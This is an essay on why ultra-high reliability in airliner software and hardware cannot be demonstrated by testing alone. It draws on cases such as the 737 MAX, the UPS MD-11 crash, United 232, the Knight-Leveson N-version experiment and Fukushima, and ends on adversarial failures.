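Ten thousand airplanes flying nonstop would need more than 11 years to log a billion hours. Even a billion hours without a failure would not be strong evidence that the true failure rate is as low as one per billion hours. At that rate, testers would see no failures about 37 percent of the time, and at twice that rate they would still see none about 14 percent of the time.

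In 1993 two papers worked out what this means for software. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what someone can conclude from a program that has run for a time T without failing. If they had no useful opinion about the program beforehand, then

chance of no failure in the next t hours = T ÷ (T + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and the same holds for any other length of time. If testers run it for 100,000 hours without a failure, which takes more than 11 years, its chance of getting through a billion hours is only about 1 in 10,000.

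Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as a careful development process, a good record for similar programs and mathematical proof. They thought these could raise confidence, but not enough to close a gap that large. A proof, for instance, shows that a program matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They explained why engineers can sometimes avoid the problem when they work with hardware. Suppose that three computers each fail once in 1,000 hours, which is easy to measure, and that any one of them can fly the airplane. If they fail independently, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This calculation doesn't work for software, because three copies of a program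 contain the same bugs and can fail together. Programs written by separate teams do better, but experiments had already found that they sometimes fail on the same inputs.

Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem either, because each repair produces a slightly different program, and the hours spent running the old version are weaker evidence about the new one. The remaining bugs are also the ones that take longest to show up.

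If an average flight lasts two hours, the 38.7 million flights of 2025 add up to about 77 million hours. At that rate, the world's airlines together reach a billion hours in 13 years. But 1,000 airplanes of one model, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 333 years. So service experience can show that airliners as a whole rarely crash, but it can't confirm the one-in-a-billion figure for a particular failure on a particular model.

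On the same assumption, the eight fatal accidents of 2025 come to about one per 10 million flight hours. British regulators once allowed roughly that rate for system failures alone, while the 2025 rate includes all causes, such as collisions and pilot error. Airliner systems therefore probably do better than their overall target, although nobody could have demonstrated this before the systems entered service.

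### Downer's explanation

Downer, in *Rational Accidents* (2024), starts from the puzzle that jetliners appear to be extremely reliable, even though tests and calculations should not be able to establish that degree of reliability.

Downer also argues that more hours of testing would not be enough, because a test always differs from real service in some ways and engineers have to judge which differences matter. Their judgment can be reasonable and still wrong, as it was about the fan speed in bird tests. A longer test would not have revealed that mistake. Calculations have the same weakness, because they rely on assumptions about which parts fail independently and which failures are possible. Downer calls the resulting crashes "rational accidents" because they can happen even if everyone did the job properly.

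Downer concludes that jetliners became reliable mainly through long service with designs that changed slowly. Most airliners since the 1950s have been metal tubes with swept wings and jet engines underneath, and thousands of nearly identical airplanes have flown every day. Investigators found flaws as they showed up, and manufacturers fixed them without introducing too many new ones. Airlines and manufacturers also had a strong financial reason to be cautious, because crashes are public and expensive. He argues that these practices are much harder to transfer to other technologies than people tend to think, since few others have so many similar copies in service or change so little.

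Concorde supports him to some extent. It was an unusual design, and the only 14 that carried passengers for airlines made fewer than 100,000 flights in all. In 2000, one ran over a strip of metal on a runway in Paris. A tire burst, a piece of it struck the wing, and leaking fuel caught fire. The crash killed 113 people. One fatal crash in so few flights is a far worse record than that of ordinary jets. But a single crash is weak evidence about the design, and the airlines had already seen several burst tires damage Concorde's wings and had not learned enough from them.

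The best reply to Downer is that his argument is mostly about what engineers can prove in advance. A floor that can withstand a 20-square-foot hole will do so whether or not anyone knows how often such holes occur. The rule against single points of failure works the same way. Engineers' inability to verify a failure rate is therefore a reason to use such rules, and it does not show that the rules contributed little to safety.

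By letting airplanes survive their failures, robust design also makes it easier to learn from experience in service, which Downer thinks matters most. After Qantas 32 landed, investigators had the airplane, the crew and most of the engine. They traced the burst disk to a badly machined oil pipe, and Rolls-Royce checked its other engines for the same defect. By contrast, a second Comet crashed before investigators knew what had destroyed the first.

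Downer's argument has more trouble explaining why new models are safe. The Boeing 777 entered service in 1995 with electronic flight controls new to Boeing's airliners, and no passenger died in a crash of one until 2013. The A380 has flown since 2007 without a fatal accident. If reliability came only from a design's own years in service, new models should have had many more early accidents. Downer can answer that they inherited most of their design from earlier airplanes, which is probably true. But they also had to meet rules on damage tolerance, holes and single failures, which regulators wrote largely in response to earlier crashes, so much of aviation's experience now reaches new airplanes through those rules.

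Downer's more recent example can also be read both ways. In January 2024 a panel that filled an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 because bolts were missing. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer treats it as an ominous sign that such a simple and preventable error could endanger a flight. Yet the floor held, the controls worked and all 177 people on board survived. They were lucky that nobody was sitting beside the panel and the airplane had only reached about 16,000 feet, where the pressure difference was smaller than at cruising altitude.

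### One sensor on the 737 MAX

The two crashes of the smaller 737 MAX 8 show how a forecast can weaken a rule that is supposed to work without forecasts. Boeing had fitted the MAX with larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how the airplane handled at steep angles. To compensate, it added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if the angle became too steep. The airplane had a sensor for this angle on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

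A single bad sensor could therefore push the nose down at the wrong time. The single-failure rule allows this only if the result is not catastrophic. Boeing judged that the result would not be catastrophic, because it expected pilots to recognize the problem within a few seconds and correct it. It rated such a failure in normal flight as only "major", which made relying on one sensor acceptable.

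On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots pulled the nose back up more than 20 times before the airplane dived into the sea, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, much the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

When Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, it reproduced the nose's movement but not the other effects of a bad sensor. In the real failures, the control column also shook to warn of a stall, and the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. The NTSB criticized this omission in 2019. Boeing later changed the software to compare both sensors and to push the nose down only once each time they register a steep angle.

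Boeing had not applied robust design to the sensor, so this was not exactly a failure of robust design. The rule requires a judgment about what happens after a part fails, and that judgment can include a forecast of how people will behave. A stricter approach would assume that the crew might do nothing useful for some time, but very few airplane functions could meet that standard for every failure.

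The industry had seen a similar problem before. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, the FAA ordered a backup stall warning with two angle sensors for that model, as The Air Current's *Searching for 40-year-old lessons for Boeing in the grounding of the DC-10* recounts. Lion Air also had a warning the day before its crash, when another crew flew the same airplane with the same fault. That crew landed safely with the help of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, but nobody grounded the airplane.

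### Chicago and Louisville

That 1979 crash closely resembles the UPS accident of November 2025. The UPS airplane was an MD-11, a three-engine jet developed from the DC-10. In both accidents, the left engine and its pylon, which attaches the engine to the wing, tore off during takeoff. Comparing the two is a good test of whether service experience protects airplanes as well as Downer's explanation suggests.

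American Airlines Flight 191 crashed just after leaving Chicago on May 25, 1979, killing all 271 people on board and two on the ground. Mechanics had earlier used a forklift to remove the engine and pylon as a single unit. The manufacturer had advised against this shortcut, and other airlines copied it, according to the former investigator Jeff Guzzetti. The method had cracked the rear of the pylon, where it attaches to the wing.

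As the engine came off, it cut hydraulic lines, and the panels that gave the left wing extra lift at low speed retracted. It also cut power to the warnings that would have alerted the crew. As the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10* explains, the pilots followed the procedure for an ordinary engine failure and slowed to the speed it specified, which was too slow for the damaged wing. The left wing stalled and the airplane rolled over.

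The NTSB concluded that a qualified crew could have handled the loss of the engine or of the panels if the warnings had worked. In its recommendation letter, the NTSB (1979) wrote that the manufacturer and the FAA had apparently not considered that maintenance could damage the pylon so badly, or allowed for one event disabling several critical systems at once. Another airline had already cracked the same part on two DC-10s, but this information did not reach everyone who needed it, one of the communication problems described in the NTSB's *Loss of engine and stall on takeoff* (1979).

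UPS Flight 2976 took off from Louisville on November 4, 2025, fifteen years to the day after Qantas 32. It climbed no more than about 30 feet above the ground, according to its altimeter, before crashing in an industrial area. The crash killed three crew members and 12 people on the ground, according to NTSB chair Homendy (2026) in *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976*.

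This time the cause was fatigue, not damage from a forklift. Two side-by-side metal lugs at the rear of the pylon hold a steel bearing, and a bolt through the bearing attaches them to the wing. Fatigue cracks started at a groove inside the bearing's outer ring and covered about 75 percent of the broken surface, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*. The broken ring changed how the load passed into the lugs, and both lugs cracked, then broke as the plane's nose came up for takeoff.

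Boeing, which had taken over the MD-11's manufacturer, had known since 2002 that the ring could break. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) reports that investigators found ten earlier cases. Operators had reported seven of them to Boeing and four to the FAA, but only two to both, and one to neither.

In 2007 mechanics found a broken ring and a cracked lug on an airplane with only 6,058 flights. Boeing's safety board decided this was not a safety issue. It reasoned that a broken bearing would not break the joint, and that if one lug failed, the other would hold. This is ordinary fail-safe reasoning, and it was wrong for much the same reason as in the Lusaka crash. An FAA official testified that the formal review had not included the lug crack, and that the decision might have been different if it had.

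Boeing redesigned the bearing without the groove and recommended the new one in letters to airlines in 2008 and 2011. The letters did not mention damage to the lugs. The 2011 letter also allowed mechanics to replace a worn bearing with another of the old design. UPS read both letters and decided it did not need to act.

In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA to postpone the first special inspection of the lugs from 19,900 flights to 29,260. The FAA agreed, based on a fatigue calculation from Boeing, even though a lug had already cracked at 6,058 flights. The airplane that crashed had made 21,043 flights, so under the old limit the inspection would have been due about 1,100 flights earlier. It might not have found the cracks, but these inspections are more sensitive than visual ones. Mechanics had last inspected the mount visually in October 2021 and had lubricated the bearing 17 days before the crash,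 according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2025).

The companies disagree about who was responsible. UPS never required the closer bearing inspection that Boeing had added to its maintenance manual. According to ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026), UPS replied that Boeing had told airlines the problem did not threaten flight safety and had not made the inspection mandatory. Boeing and FAA officials admitted at the May 2026 hearing that they had misunderstood the risk. Rhoden's *A year after UPS plane crash, South End business owners struggle* (2026) reports that the NTSB had not finished its investigation a year after the crash. The cause is therefore not yet official.

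The crash weakens any claim that long service automatically makes airplanes safe. The MD-11 was an old design based on an even older one, and people had failed to connect ten warnings over two decades. But this does not really contradict Downer, because he thinks reliability depends on the work of learning from failures, and here that work was done poorly. After the crash, UPS found broken rings on three of its other MD-11s.

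It is also a failure of robust design. Engineers had assumed that one lug could break, but a single broken bearing damaged both. According to AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design*, an FAA witness said at the hearing that the bearing should have counted as a principal structural element, a part whose failure could be catastrophic. Manufacturers must analyze such parts for damage tolerance.

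A requirement that the airplane remain flyable after losing an engine and its pylon would have covered both the forklift damage and the bearing failure. The current rules do not go that far. FAA witnesses testified that designers must assume the pylon comes off in certain emergency landings, and that the main concern there is spilled fuel. It is unclear how practical a stricter rule would be. UPS says the crash was inevitable once the pylon separated, but it has an interest in that conclusion, and the NTSB is still studying why an airplane with two engines left did not climb. FedEx resumed flying its MD-11s in May 2026. The FAA requires new bearings and more frequent inspections, which should prevent this failure, but neither would help an airplane that loses a pylon for some other reason.

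## What happens when failures are not independent?

When two parts can fail from the same cause, the second part adds much less protection than it seems to. The MD-11 that crashed at Louisville had two lugs so that one could hold if the other broke, but a single broken bearing damaged both. Engineers can calculate how much a shared cause reduces the protection, but the calculation depends on a number they seldom know well.

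### Two channels and one shared cause

Suppose an airplane has two control channels, either of which can do the whole job, and each fails once in 10,000 flights. If the failures are independent, the airplane loses both on the same flight once in 100 million flights:

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

Now suppose that 5 percent of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both. The nuclear engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simple way to handle this in the 1970s, the beta-factor model. If p is the chance that one channel fails and β is the share of its failures that have a common cause, then

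chance of losing both = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.0001 and β = 0.05, the first term is 0.000005 and the second is only 0.000000009. The airplane loses both channels about 5 times in a million flights, which is 500 times as often as under independence. A third channel hardly helps:

| Channels | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β is 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
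| 2 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 200,000 |

The second channel is still worth having because it makes total failure 20 times rarer. But the shared cause disables the third channel along with the other two.

The simple multiplication is right to within a factor of two only if β is no more than about 1 in 10,000. Confirming that would require records of tens of thousands of channel failures, with the cause of each. In practice, engineers estimate β from failures of similar equipment or from a checklist of what the channels share, and they often get a value between 1 and 10 percent. In this example, that range means between one total failure in a million flights and one in 100,000.

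The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every channel. Some causes disable only two channels out of three, and then the third is worth more than the table shows. Even so, the model suggests spending money on reducing β rather than on adding another identical channel, since halving β halves the risk and the extra channel barely changes it.

### Shared location: United 232

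On July 19, 1989, United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10 with 296 people on board, was cruising over Iowa when the fan disk of its tail engine burst. The plane needed hydraulic pressure to move its control surfaces. It had three hydraulic systems with separate fluid and pumps, but all three had lines in the tail. The burst opened lines in all three systems, and the fluid drained away.

The crew had no procedure for losing all three systems. A DC-10 instructor traveling as a passenger came forward to help, and he and the crew steered by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines. About 45 minutes later they reached the runway at Sioux City, where the airplane broke up. The crash killed 112 people, and 184 survived.

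Multiplying the failure rates of the three systems might have given a roughly correct estimate of the chance of losing all three to leaks and worn pumps. The estimate would not have applied to a burst disk, because all three systems were in its path.

The usual remedy is to place lines, wires or computers far enough apart that one event cannot reach them all. Designers then have to know where debris will fly. The FAA covers burst engine rotors under a separate rule instead of its general probability requirement. Under the guidance for that rule, manufacturers trace the paths that pieces could take, and the FAA accepts up to a 1-in-20 chance that a third of a disk, once broken off, would destroy the airplane. An engine in the tail makes separation difficult because everything that controls the tail has to pass nearby.

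After the crash, the manufacturer added a shutoff valve to one of the DC-10's hydraulic systems so that a cut line in the tail would no longer drain it. This remedy requires less forecasting than separation does, because the valve works no matter what cut the line, as long as the cut is beyond the valve.

### Shared age: Aloha 243

Boeing reinforced the skin of the 737 with straps at short intervals. It expected a crack to turn when it reached a strap, so that the skin would open in a small flap and release the cabin pressure before the damage spread.

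On April 28, 1988, about 18 feet of the upper cabin tore off an Aloha Airlines 737 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant was swept out and died, and the other 94 people on board survived. The airplane had made 89,680 flights, mostly short trips between islands in salty air. The adhesive in a long joint had come loose, so the rivets carried more of the load. Small cracks grew from many neighboring rivet holes and joined into one. The straps meant to turn a growing crack could not turn this one, because the metal ahead of it had already cracked.

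Suppose rivets sit 25 mm apart in 5 mm holes, leaving 20 mm of metal between holes. A single 5 mm crack might be harmless in otherwise good skin, but if one grows from each side of every hole, only 10 mm of sound metal remains in each gap, half the original amount along the entire row.

Engineers call fatigue cracking at many points at once widespread fatigue damage. It can affect one part, such as along a row of rivet holes, or several similar parts side by side. Damage tolerance, which schedules inspections based on how a crack grows, works poorly for this kind of damage. The cracks are too small to find reliably at first, and they grow quickly once they begin to affect one another, so inspectors may not get several chances to find them.

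The rivet holes cracked together because they had all been through the same flights. Gribble's storage machines ran out of memory together for a similar reason.

Regulators responded with an age limit for airframes, known as the limit of validity. To set it, a manufacturer has to estimate how many flights an airframe can make before widespread cracking begins. The evidence comes mostly from fatigue tests on whole airframes and from taking old airplanes apart. The limit therefore depends on the kind of forecast that designers used for safe life, and the Comet and KC-135 tests showed how wrong such a forecast can be. Airlines keep inspecting airframes up to the limit, which makes an error less dangerous, but widespread cracking is the damage those inspections are least likely to catch.

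### Shared maintenance: Eastern 855

Early on May 5, 1983, mechanics replaced a small magnetic plug in the oil system of each engine on an Eastern Air Lines L-1011, a three-engine jet. The plugs collect metal particles, an early sign of engine wear. The mechanics installed all three plugs without the rubber seals that keep the oil in. Eastern had already had 12 incidents involving these plugs and seals in less than two years.

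The airplane left Miami for Nassau carrying 172 people. One engine lost oil pressure, so the crew shut it down and turned back. The gauges then showed the other two engines running out of oil. The crew suspected the gauges were wrong, because it seemed almost impossible for three engines to lose their oil at once. Then those two engines stopped too. The airplane glided from about 13,000 feet down to 4,000 before the crew managed to restart the first engine, and they landed safely using only that one.

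The crew's reasoning would have been sound if the engine failures had been independent. If each engine lost its oil once in 100,000 flights, all three would lose it on the same flight only once in a million billion flights, and an electrical fault in the gauges would be a far better explanation. Assuming independence can therefore mislead a system's operators as well as its designers.

Airlines can reduce this risk by having different mechanics work on each engine, or by doing the work on different days. For twin-engine airplanes that fly long routes far from airports, the FAA now restricts one person from doing the same job on both engines during one maintenance visit. An airline applying this rule has to know which jobs could stop an engine, but not which mistake a mechanic will make. Two mechanics can still make the same mistake if they take incomplete parts from the same shelf or follow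 the same wrong page of a manual.

### Shared software: the A320 recall

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched nose-down in cruise. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, which summarizes the US investigators' preliminary report, reports that the airplane lost about 100 feet in smooth air and that there were 22 minor injuries. Technicians traced the movement to one of the airplane's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), according to AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025).

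The A320's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) back each other up. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency (BEA), reports that the upset probably happened as control switched from one to the other.

On November 28, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data the flight controls depend on. A high-energy particle can pass through a chip and change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse, which engineers call a single event upset. *Single event upset*, an article from the Belgian solar data center SIDC, explains that Airbus had tried several scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out all but this one. Daniels (2026) writes in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that Airbus found a recent software release for the ELAC susceptible to such upsets.

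Regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight, which mostly meant going back to an earlier version. About 6,000 airplanes were potentially affected, and Airbus (2025) reported on December 1 that fewer than 100 were still waiting. In the United States, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 airplanes, of which about 550 might need the change. The agency estimated that the change would take three hours of labor per airplane. It also warned that an uncommanded elevator movement could, at worst, overstress the airplane and bring it down.

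The cause is not fully settled. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), the European order that replaced the emergency one in July, describes the computer's malfunction as a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. The US investigation was still open when Daniels wrote.

If Airbus's explanation is right, the two ELACs shared a weakness. A particle hits one chip, so it would very rarely upset both computers at the same moment. But a backup that runs the same software is vulnerable to the same upset, and so was every other airplane with that version. This is why one brief incident with no serious injuries led to an urgent change across a fleet of thousands. The recall went quickly because airlines could go back to an older version.

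Engineers can protect against flipped bits without forecasting when a particle will strike. They can store three copies of each critical value, so that the computer can detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the other two. A contributor to *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, describes using this method and says that US and European regulators have long required some such protection. The designer needs to know only that bits can flip and which data matter, but somebody also has to check that the protection still works after each software update.

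The Airbus A320 also has a second group of flight-control computers, with different hardware and separately written software, that can control the airplane if both ELACs stop working. Engineers usually guard against shared design mistakes this way, and how well it works depends on whether people who work separately make different mistakes.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming uses several separately written programs to do the same job. Usually, three programs receive the same data and the majority decides, so the other two can outvote a faulty one. The idea comes from hardware, where it works well. But *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which describes a later experiment led by NASA, cautions that hardware fails independently when it wears out, whereas software fails because of design mistakes.

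*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption statistically. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, all from the same specification. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile, producing 241 results along the way.

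To be accepted, a program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Each program got a different set, because a common set might have removed the same mistakes from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million tests. A program failed a case if it crashed or got any of the 241 results wrong.

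Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the cases. The average program failed on about 7 cases in 10,000.

The programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. At least two programs failed on 1,255 of the million cases. Given how often each program failed by itself, independence would have produced only about 126 such cases. Three or more programs failed on 704 cases, when independence would have produced less than one. On two cases, eight programs failed.

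Programs from the two universities shared faults, so copying among classmates alone does not explain them. One Virginia program failed in 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed in all of them too. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, who had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, allowed for an angle of zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. About half of the faults in the experiment involved two or more programs.

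Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalizing their result because they had tested only one problem, using short programs of at most about 1,000 lines of code. Most of the programmers were students with little professional experience, but the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. The million test cases were demanding because each represented an unusual event on the radar. If one such event occurred every ten minutes in service, a million would take about twenty years.

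### Hard inputs are hard for everyone

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation in 1985. They started from the idea that some inputs are harder to handle than others. Call the difficulty of an input the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Then, for two programs written in complete isolation,

chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of the difficulty

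The first term is what independence predicts. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it can't be negative. So the programs fail together more often than independence predicts unless every input is equally hard.

Suppose that 1 input in 100 is hard, that a program has a 10 percent chance of failing on a hard input, and that no program fails on the others. An average program then fails once in 1,000 inputs:

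0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

Independence would have two programs failing together once in a million inputs. But given a hard input, both fail with a chance of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100, so the true figure is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

In this example, the two programs fail together once in 10,000 inputs, 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The programmers didn't copy anything or talk to anyone. The failures are correlated because both programmers had to solve the same problem, so keeping them apart cannot remove the correlation.

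Two programs can fail together even if they contain different mistakes. Knight and Leveson noticed this in their experiment, where some faults in unrelated parts of the programs caused failures on the same inputs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examines those faults in detail. Comparing two programs line by line and finding no common mistake therefore does not show that they will fail independently.

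### How much different designs still help

Voting among separately written programs still reduced failures in the experiment. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a single program failed on average 7 times in 10,000, while a majority in a group of three failed 4 times in 100,000, or about 18 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that voting would have made failures more than 600 times rarer.

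The NASA experiment, with 20 programs from four universities, had a similar result. A single program failed 6 times in 1,000 on average, and a group of three failed 2 times in 10,000, about 30 times less often. The researchers again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Gains like these are useful for many purposes, but they fall far short of what a designer would need to reach one failure in a billion hours with ordinary programs.

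Knight and Leveson were replying to Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist who had helped invent the method, and several of his former students. These critics argued that the 27 programs came from a casual process and that a disciplined one would have removed most of the faults. They had found few identical faults in their own experiment with six programs. Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had counted faults but had not tested whether the programs failed at the same time. They also pointed out that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less freedom to differ.

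Knight and Leveson had the stronger case on independence, because they had measured it and the NASA experiment gave the same result. The critics' claim that better development would help is plausible, but they had no failure rates to support it. The dispute also revealed a practical problem with having programs vote on intermediate results. The programs must all calculate the same ones, which makes them more alike.

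In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that deliberately use different methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, two programs can fail together even less often than independent ones. But to arrange this, designers have to know which inputs are hard for each method, and if they knew that, they could often fix the problem directly.

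Two different programs are most useful where a system can safely stop. Knight and Leveson give the example of railway signals around Gothenburg in Sweden, where two programs checked each other and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and a lasting disagreement disconnected the system, which the crew could land without. Both systems only had to detect a fault, not work out which program was right. But both programs could still make the same mistake at the same time, and comparing them would not reveal it.

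Independence between failures is also very hard to verify. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates airliners require, for much the same reason that nobody can confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours by testing.

Cost used to be the main practical objection to writing several versions. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions much cheaper and that people have started to experiment with them again. But hard inputs are still as hard, and programs from a single model may well have more in common than programs by students 3,000 miles apart. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes having different AI models vote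 on decisions, which would also depend on the models failing independently.

### Searching for the link

To show the FAA that failures are independent, a manufacturer has to look for connections between them. Aircraft engineers usually do this in three ways:

- They go through the airplane zone by zone and ask what else is nearby. In the tail of a DC-10, they would find three hydraulic systems within reach of one engine.
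- They pick an event, such as a fire, a burst tire or a disintegrating engine, and follow everything it could damage.
- They compare parts that are supposed to back each other up, and ask whether they share a design, a supplier, a power source, a software version or a maintenance task.

Each of these searches is a kind of forecasting, because an engineer can miss a link between parts as easily as a cause of failure. Knight and Leveson mention an airplane that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triple system. Somebody checking those parts for a shared location or power supply could have found nothing wrong. But there are usually fewer possible links than possible causes of failure. Once engineers know that two computers share a power supply, they can give each its own without predicting whether a short circuit, a loose plug or a spilled drink would have cut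 the power.

FAA guidance lists eleven design principles, including backups, separation, warnings to the crew and ways to limit the damage from a failure, and advises that a safe design usually needs at least two of them. One of the eleven is to leave a margin for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions". A margin can help with links between failures that the search missed, but it does little when all three hydraulic systems have lost their fluid.

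### Fukushima and portable backups

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off outside electricity to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The three running reactors shut down automatically, but their fuel still needed cooling, and the backup diesel generators started up to power it. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 meters high flooded the plant, which the operator had prepared for a wave of about 6 meters.

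The Fukushima Daiichi plant had 13 backup generators, and the flood left only one usable. Many were in basements. Some were cooled by air instead of seawater, so they did not all share the same design. Two of the air-cooled generators stayed dry, but the water reached the electrical panels that connected them to the reactors. The surviving generator, also air-cooled, supplied two reactors that had been shut down for inspection before the earthquake, and operators kept both safe. The fuel melted in the three reactors that had been running.

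If each generator had failed independently once in 100 attempts, the chance of losing any particular 12 would have been one in a trillion trillion. Because most of the equipment was at a similar height, the real chance was close to the chance of a large enough wave. The operator's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could exceed 15 meters, but the company had not built defenses against one that high. Acting on that forecast could have prevented the accident.

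The United States responded with a method closer to designing for assumed damage. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plant operators to prepare for every reactor on a site to lose all normal and backup AC power and its usual source of cooling water at the same time. Operators must prepare for this loss whatever its cause, so they cannot avoid the requirement by arguing that their site has no tsunamis.

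The industry responded with a stock of portable pumps, generators, hoses and cables, which it calls FLEX. Batteries and other installed equipment keep the reactor cool at first. Workers then bring out the portable equipment and connect it at one of two separate points, in case the other is under water or debris. Two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, hold more equipment and can deliver it within about a day.

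Operators still have to forecast a few things. They need to know how long the batteries will last, because that determines how quickly workers must connect a generator. They have to store portable pumps and other equipment in buildings that will survive the earthquake, flood or storm that disables the plant. The roads also have to be passable. At Fukushima, workers had just laid a cable from a power truck to one of the reactors when a hydrogen explosion at a neighboring reactor damaged the cable. FLEX equipment has not yet faced an accident on that scale, so the best evidence for it comes from drills and inspections.

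## What happens when an opponent chooses the failure?

When an opponent chooses the failure, the rarity of the dangerous conditions matters less than whether the opponent can bring one about. A flood reaches a nuclear plant's portable pumps only if they happen to be in its path, but a saboteur can find out where they are and attack them first. Designers can still plan for an assumed amount of damage, but they have to expect it in the worst place, and an opponent who knows how much damage the design can withstand may try to cause more.

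### Rare conditions and reachable ones

Suppose a system works in 999,999 conditions out of a million and fails in the remaining one. If conditions arise at random, the chance of failure over n independent trials is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ

| Random trials | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | 63 percent |
| 5 million | 99.3 percent |

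An opponent who never tries the same condition twice will do better than this, finding the weakness within a million tries, and one who already knows where the weakness is needs only one try.

If engineers make a weakness ten times rarer, the random failures it causes become ten times rarer. The change does nothing against an opponent who knows the weakness, and little against one who can make 100 million tries at almost no cost.

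Opponents can also learn from failed tries, so a very rare weakness can still be easy to find. A six-digit lock has a million combinations, but if it clicks whenever one digit is right, a thief can find the digits one at a time in at most 60 tries.

This reasoning depends on tries being easy and failed ones having no consequences. A bank card has 10,000 possible four-digit codes, but a thief who gets three guesses has a 3 in 10,000 chance of finding the right one. Someone attacking an airplane usually gets one try and may be caught, but someone attacking a program can often run their own copy and automate the search. The difference between failures that happen by chance and failures an opponent chooses is therefore greatest for software.

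### Average loss and worst loss

Engineers who design against chance usually try to reduce the expected loss, which weights each possible loss by its probability:

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

Against an opponent, designers may do better to look at the largest loss on their list of possible failures, however unlikely it seems. The minimax rule is to choose the design whose largest loss is smallest.

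In the strip of woodland with four firebreaks, placing the breaks to suit the usual sparks reduced the average loss to 10 acres but left two compartments of 40 acres. Spacing them evenly kept every fire to 20 acres. An arsonist who wants to do the most damage will burn 40 acres in the first layout and 20 in the second, so even spacing is the minimax choice.

But even spacing doubles the average loss from ordinary sparks. If arsonists start a fraction q of the fires, the first layout loses on average

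10 × (1 − q) + 40 × q = 10 + 30q acres

This is less than 20 acres unless arsonists start more than a third of the fires. A forester who has never heard of arson in the area would probably be wrong to use minimax. Choosing between the two rules therefore involves forecasting whether there is an opponent.

### When attackers respond to the estimate

After September 11, 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted a method for terrorism that engineers had developed for accidents at nuclear reactors. It multiplied three estimates:

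risk = chance of an attack × chance that it succeeds × harm if it succeeds

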